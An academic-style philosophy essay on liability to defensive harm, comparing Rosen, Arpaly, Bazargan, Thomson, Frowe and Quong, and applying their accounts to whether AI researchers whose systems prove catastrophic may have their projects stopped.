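People who don't know they are doing something wrong usually have an excuse, unless the ignorance is their own fault. Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), gives the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen. He would have known the danger if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith distinguishes the unwitting harmful act from his earlier failure to keep up, and asks whether blame for the failure carries over to the act.

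Alexander (2021) thinks that Decina, a driver who knows he has seizures, is culpable for getting behind the wheel, whether or not he then has a seizure. On this view, Decina is not culpable for anything he does during the seizure, however much harm his car causes.

Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), extends this kind of tracing into a general argument. If someone acts wrongly out of ignorance, she is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant, which means that she failed in some duty to find out or to think. But if she didn't realise she had that duty, she failed in it out of ignorance too, and the same question arises about that ignorance. She is to blame only if, at some point in this chain, she did something she knew was wrong. Rosen later concluded that we can rarely be confident that this happened, so we can rarely be confident that anyone is blameworthy.

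The same disagreement arises over punishing people who cause deaths through risks they never noticed. In *What's Wrong with Involuntary Manslaughter?*, Garvey describes a prior-choice theory, under which the state may punish such a person only if her ignorance resulted from an earlier culpable choice. Under a rival hypothetical-choice theory, as the name suggests, whether the state may punish her depends on what she would have chosen had she known.

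Other philosophers think ignorance can itself reveal something blameworthy. Nomy Arpaly, whose view Arneson summarises, holds that blame depends on a person's good or ill will, and that being oblivious or indifferent to morally relevant facts shows a lack of good will. On this view, someone can be to blame without knowingly doing wrong. This also seems to cover motivated reasoning. A person whose wish to continue her work leads her to believe it is safe may care too little about the people at risk without realising it.

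Arneson's view is between Rosen's and Arpaly's. He thinks people are blameworthy if they don't make a conscientious effort to work out what they owe others and then to do it. A man who tries hard but reaches false moral conclusions because of a bad upbringing is not to blame. But people may also misjudge how much effort a situation calls for, so Arneson adds that they must make a conscientious effort to get that right too. He recognises that this starts a regress, which he supposes is harmless. A very similar regress leads Rosen to doubt whether we can blame people at all.

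### An unread safety report

Suppose a researcher is about to release a system when a colleague sends her a report on its safety. Any competent reader would see from the report that the system is dangerous. She doesn't open it, and she releases the system believing it is safe. Whether she is to blame depends on why she didn't open the report.

She might suspect that the report contains bad news and file it away unread so that she can truthfully say she knew of no problem. This is wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. If the researcher knew that she ought to read the report, Rosen, Arpaly and Arneson could all blame her, but she can hardly claim to have acted in good faith. The Model Penal Code treats awareness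 of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that the fact doesn't exist, and she may have no such belief.

Suppose instead that she receives forty reports a month, all the previous ones were reassuring, and it doesn't occur to her that this one might be different. Rosen would excuse her because she hasn't knowingly done anything wrong. On Arpaly's view, it would depend on whether the oversight shows indifference. It would help to know whether she would have read a report about the brakes on her own car. If she would have left that unread too, she is probably disorganised rather than callous.

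In the most difficult version, she has convinced herself that the colleagues who write these reports are alarmists, and honestly thinks that reading another would waste an afternoon. She formed this opinion soon after the reports began to threaten her release date. Rosen would blame her only if she knew at some point that she was making excuses. Arpaly could blame her anyway, because the researcher let a deadline determine how seriously she took a danger to other people. Arneson would ask whether she had honestly tried to find out if her colleagues deserved to be ignored.

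Rosen's view seems too lenient here. If only knowing wrongdoing counts, the better a researcher is at deceiving herself, the less likely she is to be liable. But Arpaly's view has a problem too, since outsiders who think a researcher is mistaken will be quick to conclude that she doesn't care. An honest error and a self-serving one can look alike from outside, and the researcher may not be able to tell them apart either.

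Even if she is to blame, it may not be for the catastrophe. On Alexander's approach, her culpability depends on what she thought she was risking when she put the report aside. If she thought there was a small chance that it described a minor fault, she is only slightly culpable, even if millions die. Critics of the culpability account could reasonably doubt that so much should depend on her thoughts in those few seconds.

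The responsibility account avoids most of these difficulties. Bazargan considers a version of Caller who would have learned that terrorists were rigging phones if she had read that day's newspaper. He thinks she isn't responsible for the explosion if she had no way of knowing that it was risky not to read the paper, but would be if the paper was known for warning readers about dangerous everyday activities. A safety report is more like a newspaper known for such warnings, because everyone who receives one knows what it is for.

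### Must the victims of blameless people give way?

On the culpability account, neither Resident nor Driver is liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people find it implausibly restrictive to say that their victims may not defend themselves. Arneson acknowledges that war raises the same problem on a larger scale. Soldiers on the unjust side may be blameless because they have been misled about the facts, but it is hard to believe that this makes it wrong to stop them by force.

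One reply is that defensive harm can be justified without liability. Ferzan accepts that force can sometimes be permissible against a person who has forfeited no rights, and she mentions Quong's agent-relative prerogative as an example. The twin could then defend himself against Resident. But Resident could fight back, and a passing police officer would have no special reason to side with the twin. Most people think the officer should side with him, since he only wanted to use the telephone.

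Arneson accepts something close to this result. When an attacker and his target are both blameless and one of them must die, he sees no more reason for it to be the attacker than the target, and thinks that ideally they would toss a coin. This follows naturally from the idea that only blame matters, but it halves the twin's chance of surviving because of someone else's mistake.

In the AI case, outsiders do have a reason to take sides, because stopping the project would be the lesser evil even if every researcher had kept her rights. The objection is therefore much less damaging in the case of blameless researchers than in Resident's case.

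### Bazargan's middle position

Bazargan's combined justification for killing Driver, which he calls the hybrid account, draws on both sides by making her liable to some harm but not to death. He treats culpability as a high degree of responsibility, above a certain threshold.

His numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that Driver is 5 per cent responsible for threatening to kill the pedestrian. She is then liable to whatever harm a fully culpable person would be liable to for threatening 5 per cent as much. Suppose also that fully culpable people are liable to ten times as much harm as blameless people who threaten the same harm. Ten times 5 per cent is 50 per cent, so Driver is liable to half the harm of death.

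The pedestrian is twenty and would lose sixty years of life. If Driver would also lose sixty years, she is liable to a harm as bad as losing thirty, and killing her would inflict a further thirty years' loss to which she is not liable. That further loss has to be justified as the lesser evil. If this justification requires averting ten times as much harm as it permits, killing Driver would have to save three hundred years of life, and it would save only sixty.

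Bazargan's solution is to discount the extra harm when it falls on the more responsible person. Killing either of them would be unfair, since neither is liable to death. Letting the pedestrian die would add a comparative unfairness, because she would bear the harm while someone more responsible for it escaped. He doesn't say how large the discount should be, but on these figures it would have to cut the extra thirty years to six. A four-fifths reduction is a lot to base on a 5 per cent share of responsibility. The case for stopping research depends much less on the discount, because closing a project may not inflict more harm than its staff are liable to.

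Bazargan's account has two advantages over the simpler view that Driver is liable to death. The first concerns repeated killing. Almost everyone agrees that a pedestrian may not kill several careful drivers, one after another, to save himself. McMahan's explanation is that each driver suffers more than her fair share of harm, which leaves a "residual injustice" that eventually outweighs the pedestrian's claim. Bazargan replies that if the drivers have lost their right to life, nobody has treated them unjustly. On his own view, each killing infringes a right, and the infringements add up. The second advantage is that this infringement also explains why Driver's family should receive compensation for the part of the harm to which she was not liable.

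The result changes when a disaster has many victims. Bazargan imagines a careful driver who transports volatile materials and, through bad luck, is about to cause an explosion that will kill twenty people. If she is 5 per cent responsible, her share is 5 per cent of twenty deaths, or one death, so she is liable to death. He finds this plausible, though he expects Ferzan and Rodin to disagree. He assumes that harms to separate people can be added together.

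If a person's degree of responsibility can be multiplied by the number of deaths, the middle position gives blameless researchers very little protection from defensive harm when a catastrophe is at stake. A researcher who was 5 per cent responsible for a thousand deaths would have a share equal to fifty deaths, and almost any defensive measure against them would be proportionate to that share. But someone in Caller's position has no responsibility at all, so their share would be zero however many people died. A blameless researcher's liability would then depend on whether they were minimally responsible or not responsible at all.

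Bazargan allows one further exception. Critics of the responsibility account object that it would permit killing a paramedic whose ambulance goes out of control through no fault of hers. Bazargan thinks outsiders may not kill her, because people benefit from ambulances and would agree to the risks they bring. He doesn't think ordinary driving is beneficial enough to justify the same exception. Medical AI researchers might hope to qualify, but they would have to show that the public would accept a risk of catastrophe for the benefits of their work.

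### Which of the four researchers is to blame?

The well-founded researcher is not to blame for anything, so she is not liable to any harm. It makes no difference whether she is like Driver or like Caller, which was the crucial question on the responsibility account.

The unfounded researcher should have known better, but Ferzan's conditions don't include negligence. She would be liable if she held her belief because she knowingly ignored evidence. If she held it out of wishful thinking or indifference, she would be liable only if Arpaly is right that these are blameworthy in themselves. Arneson would excuse her if she had made an honest effort and got it wrong. Whether her firm could be culpable even if she was not is a separate question.

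The risk-accepting researcher knows about the danger, so she is reckless if the risk is unjustifiable. If the risk is justifiable on her evidence, she is as innocent as Driver. The case is harder if she has the facts right but relies on a false moral principle, for example that benefits to many people can justify any risk to others who never agreed to it. Alexander would count her as culpable, because he defines a culpable aggressor as someone whose act would be unjustifiable if the facts were as she believed, whatever she thinks about its morality. Arneson would excuse her if she had thought hard and conscientiously about the principle.

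The lesser-evil researcher's position changes most. On the responsibility account she is liable, because she knows that her work is dangerous and is wrong about what others would do in her place. But under Alexander's definition, her culpability depends on what she believes the facts are, and if others really would do something worse, her work might well be justified. So she may not be culpable at all, even though she knows more about the danger than the researcher who never read the report. But her belief about the others is also convenient for somebody who wants to continue her work. If she holds it for that reason, Arpaly could blame her, just as Arpaly could blame the researcher who dismissed her colleagues as alarmists.

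## Causal and threat-based accounts: liability for posing the threat

The causal account of liability does not require us to know whether the researcher who dismissed her colleagues as alarmists was to blame. That would depend on why she dismissed them, which she might not know herself. On this account, a person is liable if she will otherwise violate someone's right not to be harmed, and she can do so without being at fault, or even without doing anything. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) gives the best-known argument for this view. If Thomson is correct, a researcher whose system is about to kill people has no right against the proportionate harm needed to stop it, however careful the researcher was.

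### Thomson's argument

Thomson starts with a man who hates you and is driving a truck at you across a meadow. You have an anti-tank gun, and she thinks it obvious that you may blow up the truck with him in it. She then changes the case to see which features matter. In the second, a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so he is trying to run you down through no fault of his own. The third is the case of the man pushed off a cliff, with you as the sunbather below. He will survive if he lands on you, but you won't. You can save yourself only by shifting your awning, which will send him past your deck and down onto the road.

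Thomson thinks you may save yourself in all three cases. If so, the first driver's malice can't be what justifies killing him, because the drugged driver has none. His attack on you can't be the justification either, because the falling man isn't attacking anyone. She thinks the view that killing the drugged driver is wrong but excusable reflects "an excessively high-minded conception of the requirements of morality".

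What the three men have in common is that each will kill you unless you kill him. But that isn't enough of a justification. If the malicious driver had a gun too, he could truthfully say that you were about to kill him, yet he plainly may not shoot you. Thomson therefore adds a claim about rights. Applied to Falling Person, her argument goes like this:

1. Falling Person has no right to kill the man at the bottom of the well.
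2. So he has a right that she not kill him.
3. So if she lands on him and kills him, she will violate his right.
4. She will kill him unless he kills her.
5. So she lacks a right that he not kill her, and he may do it.

The move from the first step to the second relies on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of rights. On that analysis, if I am not at liberty to do something to you, you have a claim against me that I not do it. Most of the controversy is about the third step, because Falling Person isn't doing anything.

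Thomson thinks that we overrate the importance of fault in ethics. In her example, Alfred wants his dying wife dead and buys her what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson holds that it is permissible for him to give it to her, although he would be gravely at fault for doing so. By the same reasoning, a conscientious researcher whose system is lethal may be liable to severe defensive harm, even though a malicious researcher whose system is harmless is liable to none.

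On Thomson's account, you may not kill someone to stop him taking your hat, even if he is a villain, because your right to the hat isn't stringent enough. For harms between losing a hat and losing your life, such as the loss of a foot, she allows that fault might make a difference. She also leaves open what a defender may do when the harm is only probable, as it is with any real AI project. Her argument therefore bears on the four researchers only because we are supposing that their work will in fact be catastrophic.

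On Thomson's view, other people may also step in to help the victim, and the person who poses the threat may not fight back. She thinks either all of these permissions and prohibitions hold or none do, because they all follow from the fact that he is about to violate a right. A regulator could therefore act for the public without being in danger itself.

### Falling stones and people in the way

Several critics, including McMahan and Otsuka, object that if a person can violate a right just by falling, so can a stone, since stones have no right to kill people either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frances Kamm with the reply that anyone who thinks Falling Person has a right not to be killed presumably thinks so because she is a moral agent, which a stone isn't. Thomson can therefore restrict her argument to moral agents. People also seem able to fail in their duties without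 exercising agency. If I promise to meet you for lunch and forget, I have broken my promise, even though I didn't choose to forget.

This answers the objection about stones, but it doesn't show that Falling Person is failing in a duty. Someone who misses a lunch appointment could at least have written down the time, whereas Falling Person can do nothing about her fall. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, argues that nobody can have a duty not to be hurled at someone else, because people can't have duties they are unable to fulfil. She could have a duty to steer away if she were able to. Kamm thinks she would have to make a greater sacrifice to do so than a passer-by would to prevent the collision, and Thomson says this is easy to explain if landing on the man would violate his rights. But someone who can steer is no longer helpless, so her duty tells us little about Falling Person.

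Thomson's account also has trouble with people who are in the way. Suppose a villain is shooting at you, and your only escape is across a bridge that will hold one person. A man is already standing on it, and if you run onto the bridge he will fall to his death. Thomson says you may not do this, because he is a bystander. Frowe asks what we should say if he is standing there on purpose to trap you. He is then plausibly liable to defensive harm, yet his body blocks the bridge in the same way. If violating a right requires neither fault nor agency, both men should be liable or neither should. Thomson could distinguish them by the malicious man's intention, but then it would be hard to explain why intention doesn't matter in the case of the falling man.

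I think this objection is stronger than the one about stones. Causing a threat may still matter, but the objection suggests that causation alone can't settle who is liable.

### Innocent threats and bystanders

Otsuka starts from the claim that it is normally wrong to kill an innocent bystander to save one other person. He argues that Falling Person is no more responsible for the danger to the man in the well than a bystander would be, so she has the same moral standing, and killing her to save him is normally wrong too. McMahan reached the same conclusion independently in 1994.

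The conclusion is hard to accept in some cases. McMahan imagines a soldier fighting a just war who meets a boy of about twelve. The boy's captors have lied to him and drugged him to remove his inhibitions about killing, so he isn't responsible for what he does. He will kill the soldier unless the soldier kills him. On Otsuka's argument, the soldier normally may not kill the boy to save only himself.

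Frowe replies that these are two different ways of killing. The philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished harming someone to benefit from her presence, as when you use her body as a shield, from harming her to remove a problem she presents. The second is easier to justify. Frowe argues that killing a bystander is always exploitative, whereas killing Falling Person only eliminates a threat.

McMahan answers that this is true only because of how Frowe defines a bystander. She counts anyone who blocks an escape route as a threat, so the people whom it would be eliminative to kill don't count as bystanders. But Otsuka's argument doesn't depend on the word "bystander". Suppose a murderer is about to shoot a man, and a blameless woman is standing between them. The man's gun is too weak to shoot through her, so he would have to kill her first and then the murderer. Killing her would also be eliminative,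 and Frowe agrees that it would be wrong, so Frowe needs some other way to distinguish this woman from Falling Person.

McMahan admits that it seems permissible to kill Falling Person. He suspects that people confuse an excuse with a permission here, or carry over their judgements about guilty attackers, who are much more common.

Even if Otsuka is right, the state could close an innocent researcher's project as the lesser evil, though it would probably owe her compensation.

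### A reasonable chance to avoid being a threat

In *Defensive Killing* (2014), Frowe agrees with Thomson that people may sometimes kill innocent threats, but she doesn't think innocent threats are liable. In an abstract for a talk in Stockholm, she describes a person's moral responsibility for an unjust threat as the ground of that person's liability.

Christian Barry's *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* explains when Frowe thinks a person is not responsible for a threat. Either she exercised no agency in posing it, like Falling Person, or she reasonably believed she could avoid posing it only by bearing a greater burden than morality required. You are not responsible for a threat to bruise someone's finger if you would have to lose a leg to avoid it, but you are responsible for a threat to someone's leg if you could avoid it by bruising your own finger. So liability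 depends on whether a person had a reasonable opportunity not to endanger others.

How much she has to bear depends partly on the kind of threat she is. A direct threat is someone who is going to kill the victim. An indirect threat, like the man on the bridge, endangers the victim but is not the one who will kill him. Frowe thinks people must bear more to avoid being direct threats than indirect ones.

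This difference also explains Frowe's view of innocent threats. A direct threat has a duty to bear substantial costs to avoid killing, even if she isn't responsible for the threat, and other people may enforce that duty. Frowe thinks that Falling Person has a duty to bear most of the harm of death, though not all of it. The rest is small enough, compared with the other man's death, to justify as the lesser evil, so he or a third party may kill her. But nobody may kill an innocent indirect threat to save one person.

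McMahan finds it hard to see how Falling Person can lose her right against this harm without becoming liable to it. On the broad notion of liability that Tadros suggests, she is liable to as much harm as she has a duty to bear. Frowe reserves the word for people who have forfeited a right by what they did. The dispute is partly about what "liable" means, but McMahan also doubts that Falling Person has such a duty. She can't control where she falls, so it isn't clear which duty the man in the well would be enforcing.

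Frowe argues that a person is responsible for what her body does because she is her body. She takes this from Tadros, who has since changed his mind about killing innocent threats. McMahan tests the idea by imagining that a villain is about to drop McMahan's unconscious body on an innocent person. If McMahan makes a substantial sacrifice, the villain will instead drop a stranger's body on a different innocent person. McMahan feels a slight inclination to make the sacrifice, but he attributes it to squeamishness. He gives the example of a student who felt relieved when the family dog died on the way to the vet to be put down. The dog was no better off, but the student no longer had to take part in killing her.

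If Frowe's explanation fails, she loses her reason for asking more of an innocent direct threat than of any other innocent person. The explanation would be even harder to apply to researchers, whose bodies aren't what endangers people.

### Resisting someone who isn't liable

The man in the well could also appeal to the agent-relative prerogative that Quong defended in 2009 and 2020, since it doesn't require Falling Person to be liable. But she has the same prerogative, so if she had a ray gun of her own, she could permissibly use it on him.

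Thomson rejected Nancy Davis's earlier version of this idea. Besides raising the problem of the starving person and the baby, she objected that whatever people may do to save themselves, they may surely do to save someone they love. If the prerogative covers loved ones, there might be nobody who is permitted to help a man whom everyone finds too boring to love.

Quong limits the prerogative by ruling out using other people. McMahan notes that Quong interprets "using" broadly, so that shooting through an innocent person to reach a murderer would use the space she occupies, which she has a right to. Frowe and Otsuka have both criticised this interpretation. It would explain why the prerogative doesn't allow people to kill bystanders, but it rather stretches the notion of using someone.

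The right to resist matters less in the AI case than in the well case, because Falling Person would be fighting for her life and a researcher facing closure would usually be fighting for her work. The researcher's prerogative would hardly let her allow thousands of people to die to save a project. She might contest the closure in court, but she ought to lose on the facts we are supposing.

A more serious problem is who may act on the prerogative. Seth Lazar argues that duties to people close to us affect what counts as the lesser evil when we defend them. A government might say that its special duties to its citizens allow it to give their safety extra weight. But if the researchers are citizens of another country, their government could say the same about them. Thomson's account avoids this stalemate, because a right that someone is about to violate gives everyone the same reason to step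 in.

### The makers of the arrows

In the cases so far, the person who poses the threat is also the one who will kill. Any harm from AI research usually reaches its victims through other people's actions. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia adapts from Frowe, Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison and Andy shoots them at a victim. The victim can defend herself only by shooting Annabel or Annika. If only direct threats can be liable, she may not shoot either of them, which seems wrong because the two women are morally no better than Andy.

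David Rodin and Adil Haque have argued that liability, or at least liability to be killed, doesn't extend to people further back in the chain. To handle cases like the arrows, they make an exception for people who are in some sense working together with the killer. Frowe doubts that this exception solves the problem. She thinks the arrow-makers can be liable because they are responsible for contributing to the threat. She applies the same reasoning to war, concluding that non-combatants who intentionally contribute to an unjust war can be liable to attack.

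It is unclear whether the exception would include researchers. Annabel and Annika know what the arrows are for, whereas a team of researchers works together to build a useful system. Researchers who act in good faith fall outside the exception if it requires people to cooperate in threatening someone, but most of them fall inside it if cooperating in work that turns out to be a threat is enough. Rodin and Haque's restriction may also apply only to killing, in which case it would not necessarily protect researchers from losing a grant.

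A more moderate view is that indirect threats can be liable, but less easily. Suppose a criminal will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. Many people think you may not shoot. Now suppose instead that he will kill you unless you give him the code to a safe containing his gun, which he will use to kill that person.

Giving him the code seems easier to justify, because you would only be enabling him to kill. Someone who publishes a method that others misuse might likewise have a justification that she would lack if she ran the dangerous system herself. But this distinction helps only people who have a justification, and we are assuming that, given the facts, none of the four researchers has one.

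Researchers might also say that their own contributions were too small to count. The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers, each paid twenty dollars, pour in a litre of water apiece. A hundred litres are enough to drown her, so no single helper makes a difference. Yet it seems permissible for her to kill at least one of them if that is the only way to escape. A small share in a large harm is therefore not always an excuse, although these helpers know exactly what they are helping with. Some philosophers, including Carolina Sartorio, doubt that causal contributions come in degrees, and others think that people can be liable for a shared project without contributing anything to the harm.

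### When the system acts by itself

The causal chain might also run through the AI system itself. Barry illustrates Frowe's notion of a direct threat with Dirk, who pushes a heavy cart downhill towards Vicky. If it hits her, Dirk will have killed her, because no other agency comes between his push and her death. An AI system that chooses its own means is less like a cart, because its builder may not have foreseen what it did, and the people it harms might have been safe if it had chosen differently.

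But a thing can make choices without being responsible for them. In Thomson's second case, the drugged driver turns the truck whenever you turn, so he is acting, but this doesn't excuse the villain who drugged him. If you could save yourself by stopping either one, you ought to stop the villain. Plausibly, an intervening agent removes liability from the person behind his action, if ever, only when the agent is responsible for what he does. If present AI systems aren't moral agents, they can't take on any of the responsibility, and their builders are in much the same position as Dirk.

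Treating a system's autonomy as a break in the causal chain also has a practical drawback, since a builder could then reduce her liability by supervising the system less.

If a future system were a moral agent, the case would be more like the arrows case, with the system in Andy's place. Even then, its makers would have shaped its aims far more than Annabel shaped Andy's. They could still be indirect threats under Frowe's definitions. That would reduce the sacrifice required of them to avoid endangering people, but it wouldn't exempt a responsible person.

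Researchers who contribute by removing a safeguard are harder to classify. Barry imagines Ella, who takes away a rock that would have stopped a runaway cart. He says it isn't clear whether Frowe would call her a direct threat, since people disagree about whether Ella kills the victim, Vicky, or only allows her to die. A researcher who switches off a safety filter is in Ella's position.

### The four researchers, and one who could not have known

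On Thomson's account, all four researchers are liable if they are going to kill people, whatever their states of mind. This includes a well-founded researcher who, like Caller, neither knew nor could have known that her work was dangerous. The account is less clear about someone with a minor role in a large team. Thomson leaves room for treating a person as a bystander if her causal involvement is minimal, but she doesn't say what counts as minimal.

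Treating the four alike also seems a mistake when the burden could be divided among them. Shannon Brandt Ford criticises Thomson for giving culpability no role. He thinks that a defender who has some leeway should share the burden or risk equally with a blameless threat, if that allows both to survive. This obligation weakens, in his view, as the threat becomes more culpable. On this view, if a government closes a blameless researcher's project, the public should cover about half of her losses. It would owe the risk-accepting researcher less if she had been reckless.

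Otsuka's argument protects only the researcher who could not have known. The others are or may be responsible, so they don't have the same standing as bystanders. The prerogative doesn't make any of the researchers liable, but the people in danger could use it against any of them.

On Frowe's account, each researcher's liability depends on whether she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid posing the threat. The risk-accepting researcher did, since she knew about the danger and could have worked on something else. So did the lesser-evil researcher. She believed that quitting would be worse for the world, but whether her opportunity was reasonable depends on how much quitting would have burdened her. The unfounded researcher had the evidence and misread it, so she probably had a reasonable opportunity too. The well-founded researcher is liable if she knew that this kind of work was dangerous,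 because Frowe accepts, as McMahan does, that people who take risks should bear the consequences.

The researcher who could not have known isn't liable on Frowe's account. If she is a direct threat, she still has to bear substantial burdens to stop the harm, and others may impose them on her. If the system is an intervening agent, she is an innocent indirect threat and has to bear much less. How we classify the system makes a large difference only for this researcher, and the difference is smaller when many lives are at stake.

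Barry points out that someone can become responsible for a threat after it has begun. If Dirk stumbles against the cart by accident, he isn't responsible for setting it rolling. But if he then sees that he could raise a fence in front of Vicky by pressing a button, and doesn't bother, he becomes responsible for her still being in danger. Likewise, a researcher who learns that her released system is dangerous and could easily shut it down becomes responsible for the continuing danger if she doesn't.

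Barry thinks people who deliberately fail to prevent a threat can be liable to defensive harm even if they had nothing to do with starting it, whereas Frowe holds that a bystander can't be responsible for the threat. Suppose an engineer at another company notices the fault and could prevent the disaster with one email. If she deliberately says nothing, Barry would hold her liable to some harm, including harm greater than the trouble of writing the email. Stopping the system may be far more burdensome by the time anyone else finds the fault, and he thinks it fair that she should bear that burden because her silence increased it.

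## Quong's moral status account: liability for treating others as if they lacked rights

In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), Quong argues that people make themselves liable to defensive harm when they act as if someone else's rights didn't exist, because they show that person less concern and respect than they owe them. He calls this the moral status account. Thomson also bases liability on rights, but she thinks it is enough that someone is about to violate one, even by falling down a well onto someone. Quong's account is more lenient than the responsibility account towards careful people who have accidents, and harsher than the culpability account towards careful people who attack someone by mistake.

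### The three conditions

On Quong's account, a person is liable to defensive harm for doing something when three conditions hold:

1. Given her evidence, the act is permissible only on the assumption that someone else lacks a certain moral right.
2. The other person actually has that right.
3. As a result, the other person faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to his rights.

Resident meets all three. His evidence makes it permissible to stab the man at his door, but only because the man appears to be a killer who has lost his right not to be stabbed. Without that evidence, stabbing him would plainly be wrong. The man is in fact the killer's harmless twin, who still has that right, and Resident is coming at him with a knife.

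If the visitor had been the killer, Resident would have been right to treat him as lacking the right in question, and Resident would not be liable. So liability partly depends on luck, which Quong accepts. He says that when we treat someone as if he had no rights, we go out on a "moral limb". If we turn out to be wrong, it is more reasonable for us to be liable than for the innocent person to bear the harm.

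Quong includes apparent threats to cover people who bluff. In one of his cases, Albert points a gun at Betty's head, knowing it is unloaded, and says he is going to shoot her. She believes him and kills him. Ferzan would say that Albert is liable because he culpably made Betty believe he had forfeited his rights. Quong says he is liable because Betty has a right not to be threatened like this and Albert acts as if she didn't, whether or not he means to shoot.

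Quong assumes, like nearly everyone else in this debate, that people are liable only if they threaten to wrong someone. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In Defense of No One*, deny this. They think it is enough that a person acts impermissibly, all things considered. On their view, someone who attacks a consenting victim can be liable, and harming animals might make a person liable even if animals have no rights. This disagreement matters little for an AI catastrophe, since nearly all its human victims would have rights and would not have consented.

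### Why Driver is not liable

Driver and Resident both act permissibly given their evidence, but for different reasons. Resident's act is permissible because his victim seems to have lost a right. Quong thinks Driver's is permissible because sound moral theory allows careful driving even though it will occasionally kill someone. Each journey carries a tiny risk, and almost everybody benefits from living in a society where people can drive. This argument gives pedestrians' interests full weight and doesn't depend on any pedestrian lacking a right. So Driver isn't treating anyone as if they had no rights, and she isn't liable when her car goes out of control.

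Quong's view of Driver relies on his more general view that people have a right that others not do something only if they can reasonably demand it. Suppose a woman is about to switch on a light, unaware that the switch will cause an explosion and burn somebody. She can't distinguish this switch from any other, so she could be sure of never causing such an explosion only by living in the dark. Nobody can reasonably demand that of her, so in Quong's view the victim has no right that she leave the switch alone.

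The pedestrian may still kill Driver, but only by relying on the agent-relative prerogative, and Driver may fight back. Frowe rejects Quong's defence of Driver because she thinks the benefits of other people's journeys can't justify the risk of a trip to the cinema.

Hardly any AI researcher believes that the public has lost its rights. If a researcher's work is permissible on her evidence, it is probably because, as with Driver's journey, the danger seems small enough or the benefits seem great enough.

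### Why sincerity makes no difference

Quong shows the role of evidence by changing what Resident believes. In one variation, Resident has heard the warnings about the escaped murderer but believes, for no good reason, that the visitor is an innocent man whom somebody has drugged and made violent. Quong thinks people may defend themselves against innocent threats without assuming that the threats have lost any rights. Judged by his beliefs, then, Resident isn't treating the visitor as if the visitor lacked a right. But Quong says Resident is still liable, because his evidence indicated that the visitor was the murderer.

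In another variation, Resident has misleading evidence that somebody has drugged the visitor. Quong accepts that this Resident is not liable. Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, points out that the facts and Resident's beliefs are the same in both variations. Only his evidence differs, so his evidence must determine whether he is liable.

Quong leaves beliefs out because he thinks a right against harm is a claim on how other people behave, not on their attitudes or intentions. Others respect the right by meeting reasonable standards of conduct, and an observer can, at least in principle, check whether they have met them.

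A researcher can't defend herself by saying she sincerely believed her system was safe if her evidence didn't support that belief. Her work may not have been permissible on that evidence. Quong discusses a similar case, in which a driver speeds to get to the cinema and endangers a pedestrian. He argues that speeding would be permissible only if the pedestrian were liable to the harm, so the driver is liable if the pedestrian isn't. By the same reasoning, a researcher who ignores signs of serious danger is liable if her work is about to kill people. Her sincerity also doesn't reduce the amount of harm she is liable to, since Quong thinks that depends on the stringency of the right she threatens to violate.

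But the evidence has to be something the researcher can understand. Quong imagines that Albert is about to press a button on his phone. Someone with an advanced degree in electronics could see that the phone might be a detonator, but Albert has no such training, so the danger isn't foreseeable to him. An AI researcher is often in the expert's position, able to see evidence of danger in test results that would mean nothing to most people.

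### Quong's case against the culpability account

Quong's main argument against the culpability account is that it implies Resident isn't liable. He thinks Resident is clearly liable, and that Resident would have no complaint if the twin had to break his arms to survive.

Christie suspects that people reach this verdict because they don't really believe that Resident is blameless. When the authorities warn that a murderer nearby will attack anyone he meets, the natural response is to lock the door. Resident opens it, then lunges at a man who has shown no weapon, because he looks like the murderer, whom Resident has never met. Quong can stipulate that this is reasonable, but readers may still blame Resident.

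In Quong's Duped Soldiers case, someone convincingly tricks a group of soldiers into believing that they are attacking terrorists, when they are about to kill civilians. Peacekeepers who know the truth can stop the attack only by killing the soldiers. Quong thinks the peacekeepers should do so, even if they have to kill significantly more soldiers than the civilians they save. This can't be justified as the lesser evil, since more people would die. Christie replies that we may think it worse to kill civilians than soldiers, and that peacekeepers have a special duty to protect civilians. Both points seem right, but it isn't clear that they justify killing, say, twenty soldiers to save ten civilians if the soldiers have kept all their rights.

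Quong also argues that people can be liable when they act under duress. In one example, terrorists kidnap Albert's son and threaten to torture and kill him unless Albert kills ten innocent officials. Quong thinks Albert is liable even if we can't blame him for giving in. Christie answers that Albert may be blameworthy even if we are in no position to blame him because we might have done the same. He adds that criminal law doesn't usually accept duress as a defence to murder. This seems a good reply, and few researchers face pressure like Albert's.

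Finally, Quong observes that outside self-defence, people often have to pay for harm they weren't to blame for. Many countries make anyone who engages in certain dangerous activities compensate the victims, however careful she was. Christie thinks this kind of liability is too different to support Quong's view, because it reflects a society's agreement about how to regulate avoidable activities, and people can insure against it. By contrast, nobody can agree in advance to the rules of being attacked, and people who always refused to use force could be killed as a result.

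These differences matter less for AI research than for Resident's case. People can choose not to build a risky system, governments can set rules beforehand, and a firm could perhaps insure its staff against the closure of their project. So even if Christie is right about killing in self-defence, Quong's comparison somewhat supports the idea that a blameless researcher could be liable to lose her project.

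### Quong's case against the responsibility account

Quong accepts that nobody is liable without being responsible for a threat, but he denies that responsibility is enough. Driver is responsible in Otsuka's thin sense, but Quong finds it implausible that she is liable. He also rejects the fairness argument for the responsibility account. On his view, people lose rights because of how they treat others, not because losing them would be a fair way to share out bad luck. He therefore avoids Burri's problem about drivers who all take the same risks, since none of them is liable.

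Quong also says that people like Resident gamble with the rights of others, but Christie thinks this is a poor comparison. If I gamble with your money without your consent, I am to blame, whereas Quong says that Resident isn't. And if I lose the bet, you lose the money. For the comparison to work, Resident must be betting his own rights that the visitor has lost his, but Christie says that this only describes what Quong wants to prove. Besides, someone who thinks a murderer is at the door can't easily decline to gamble.

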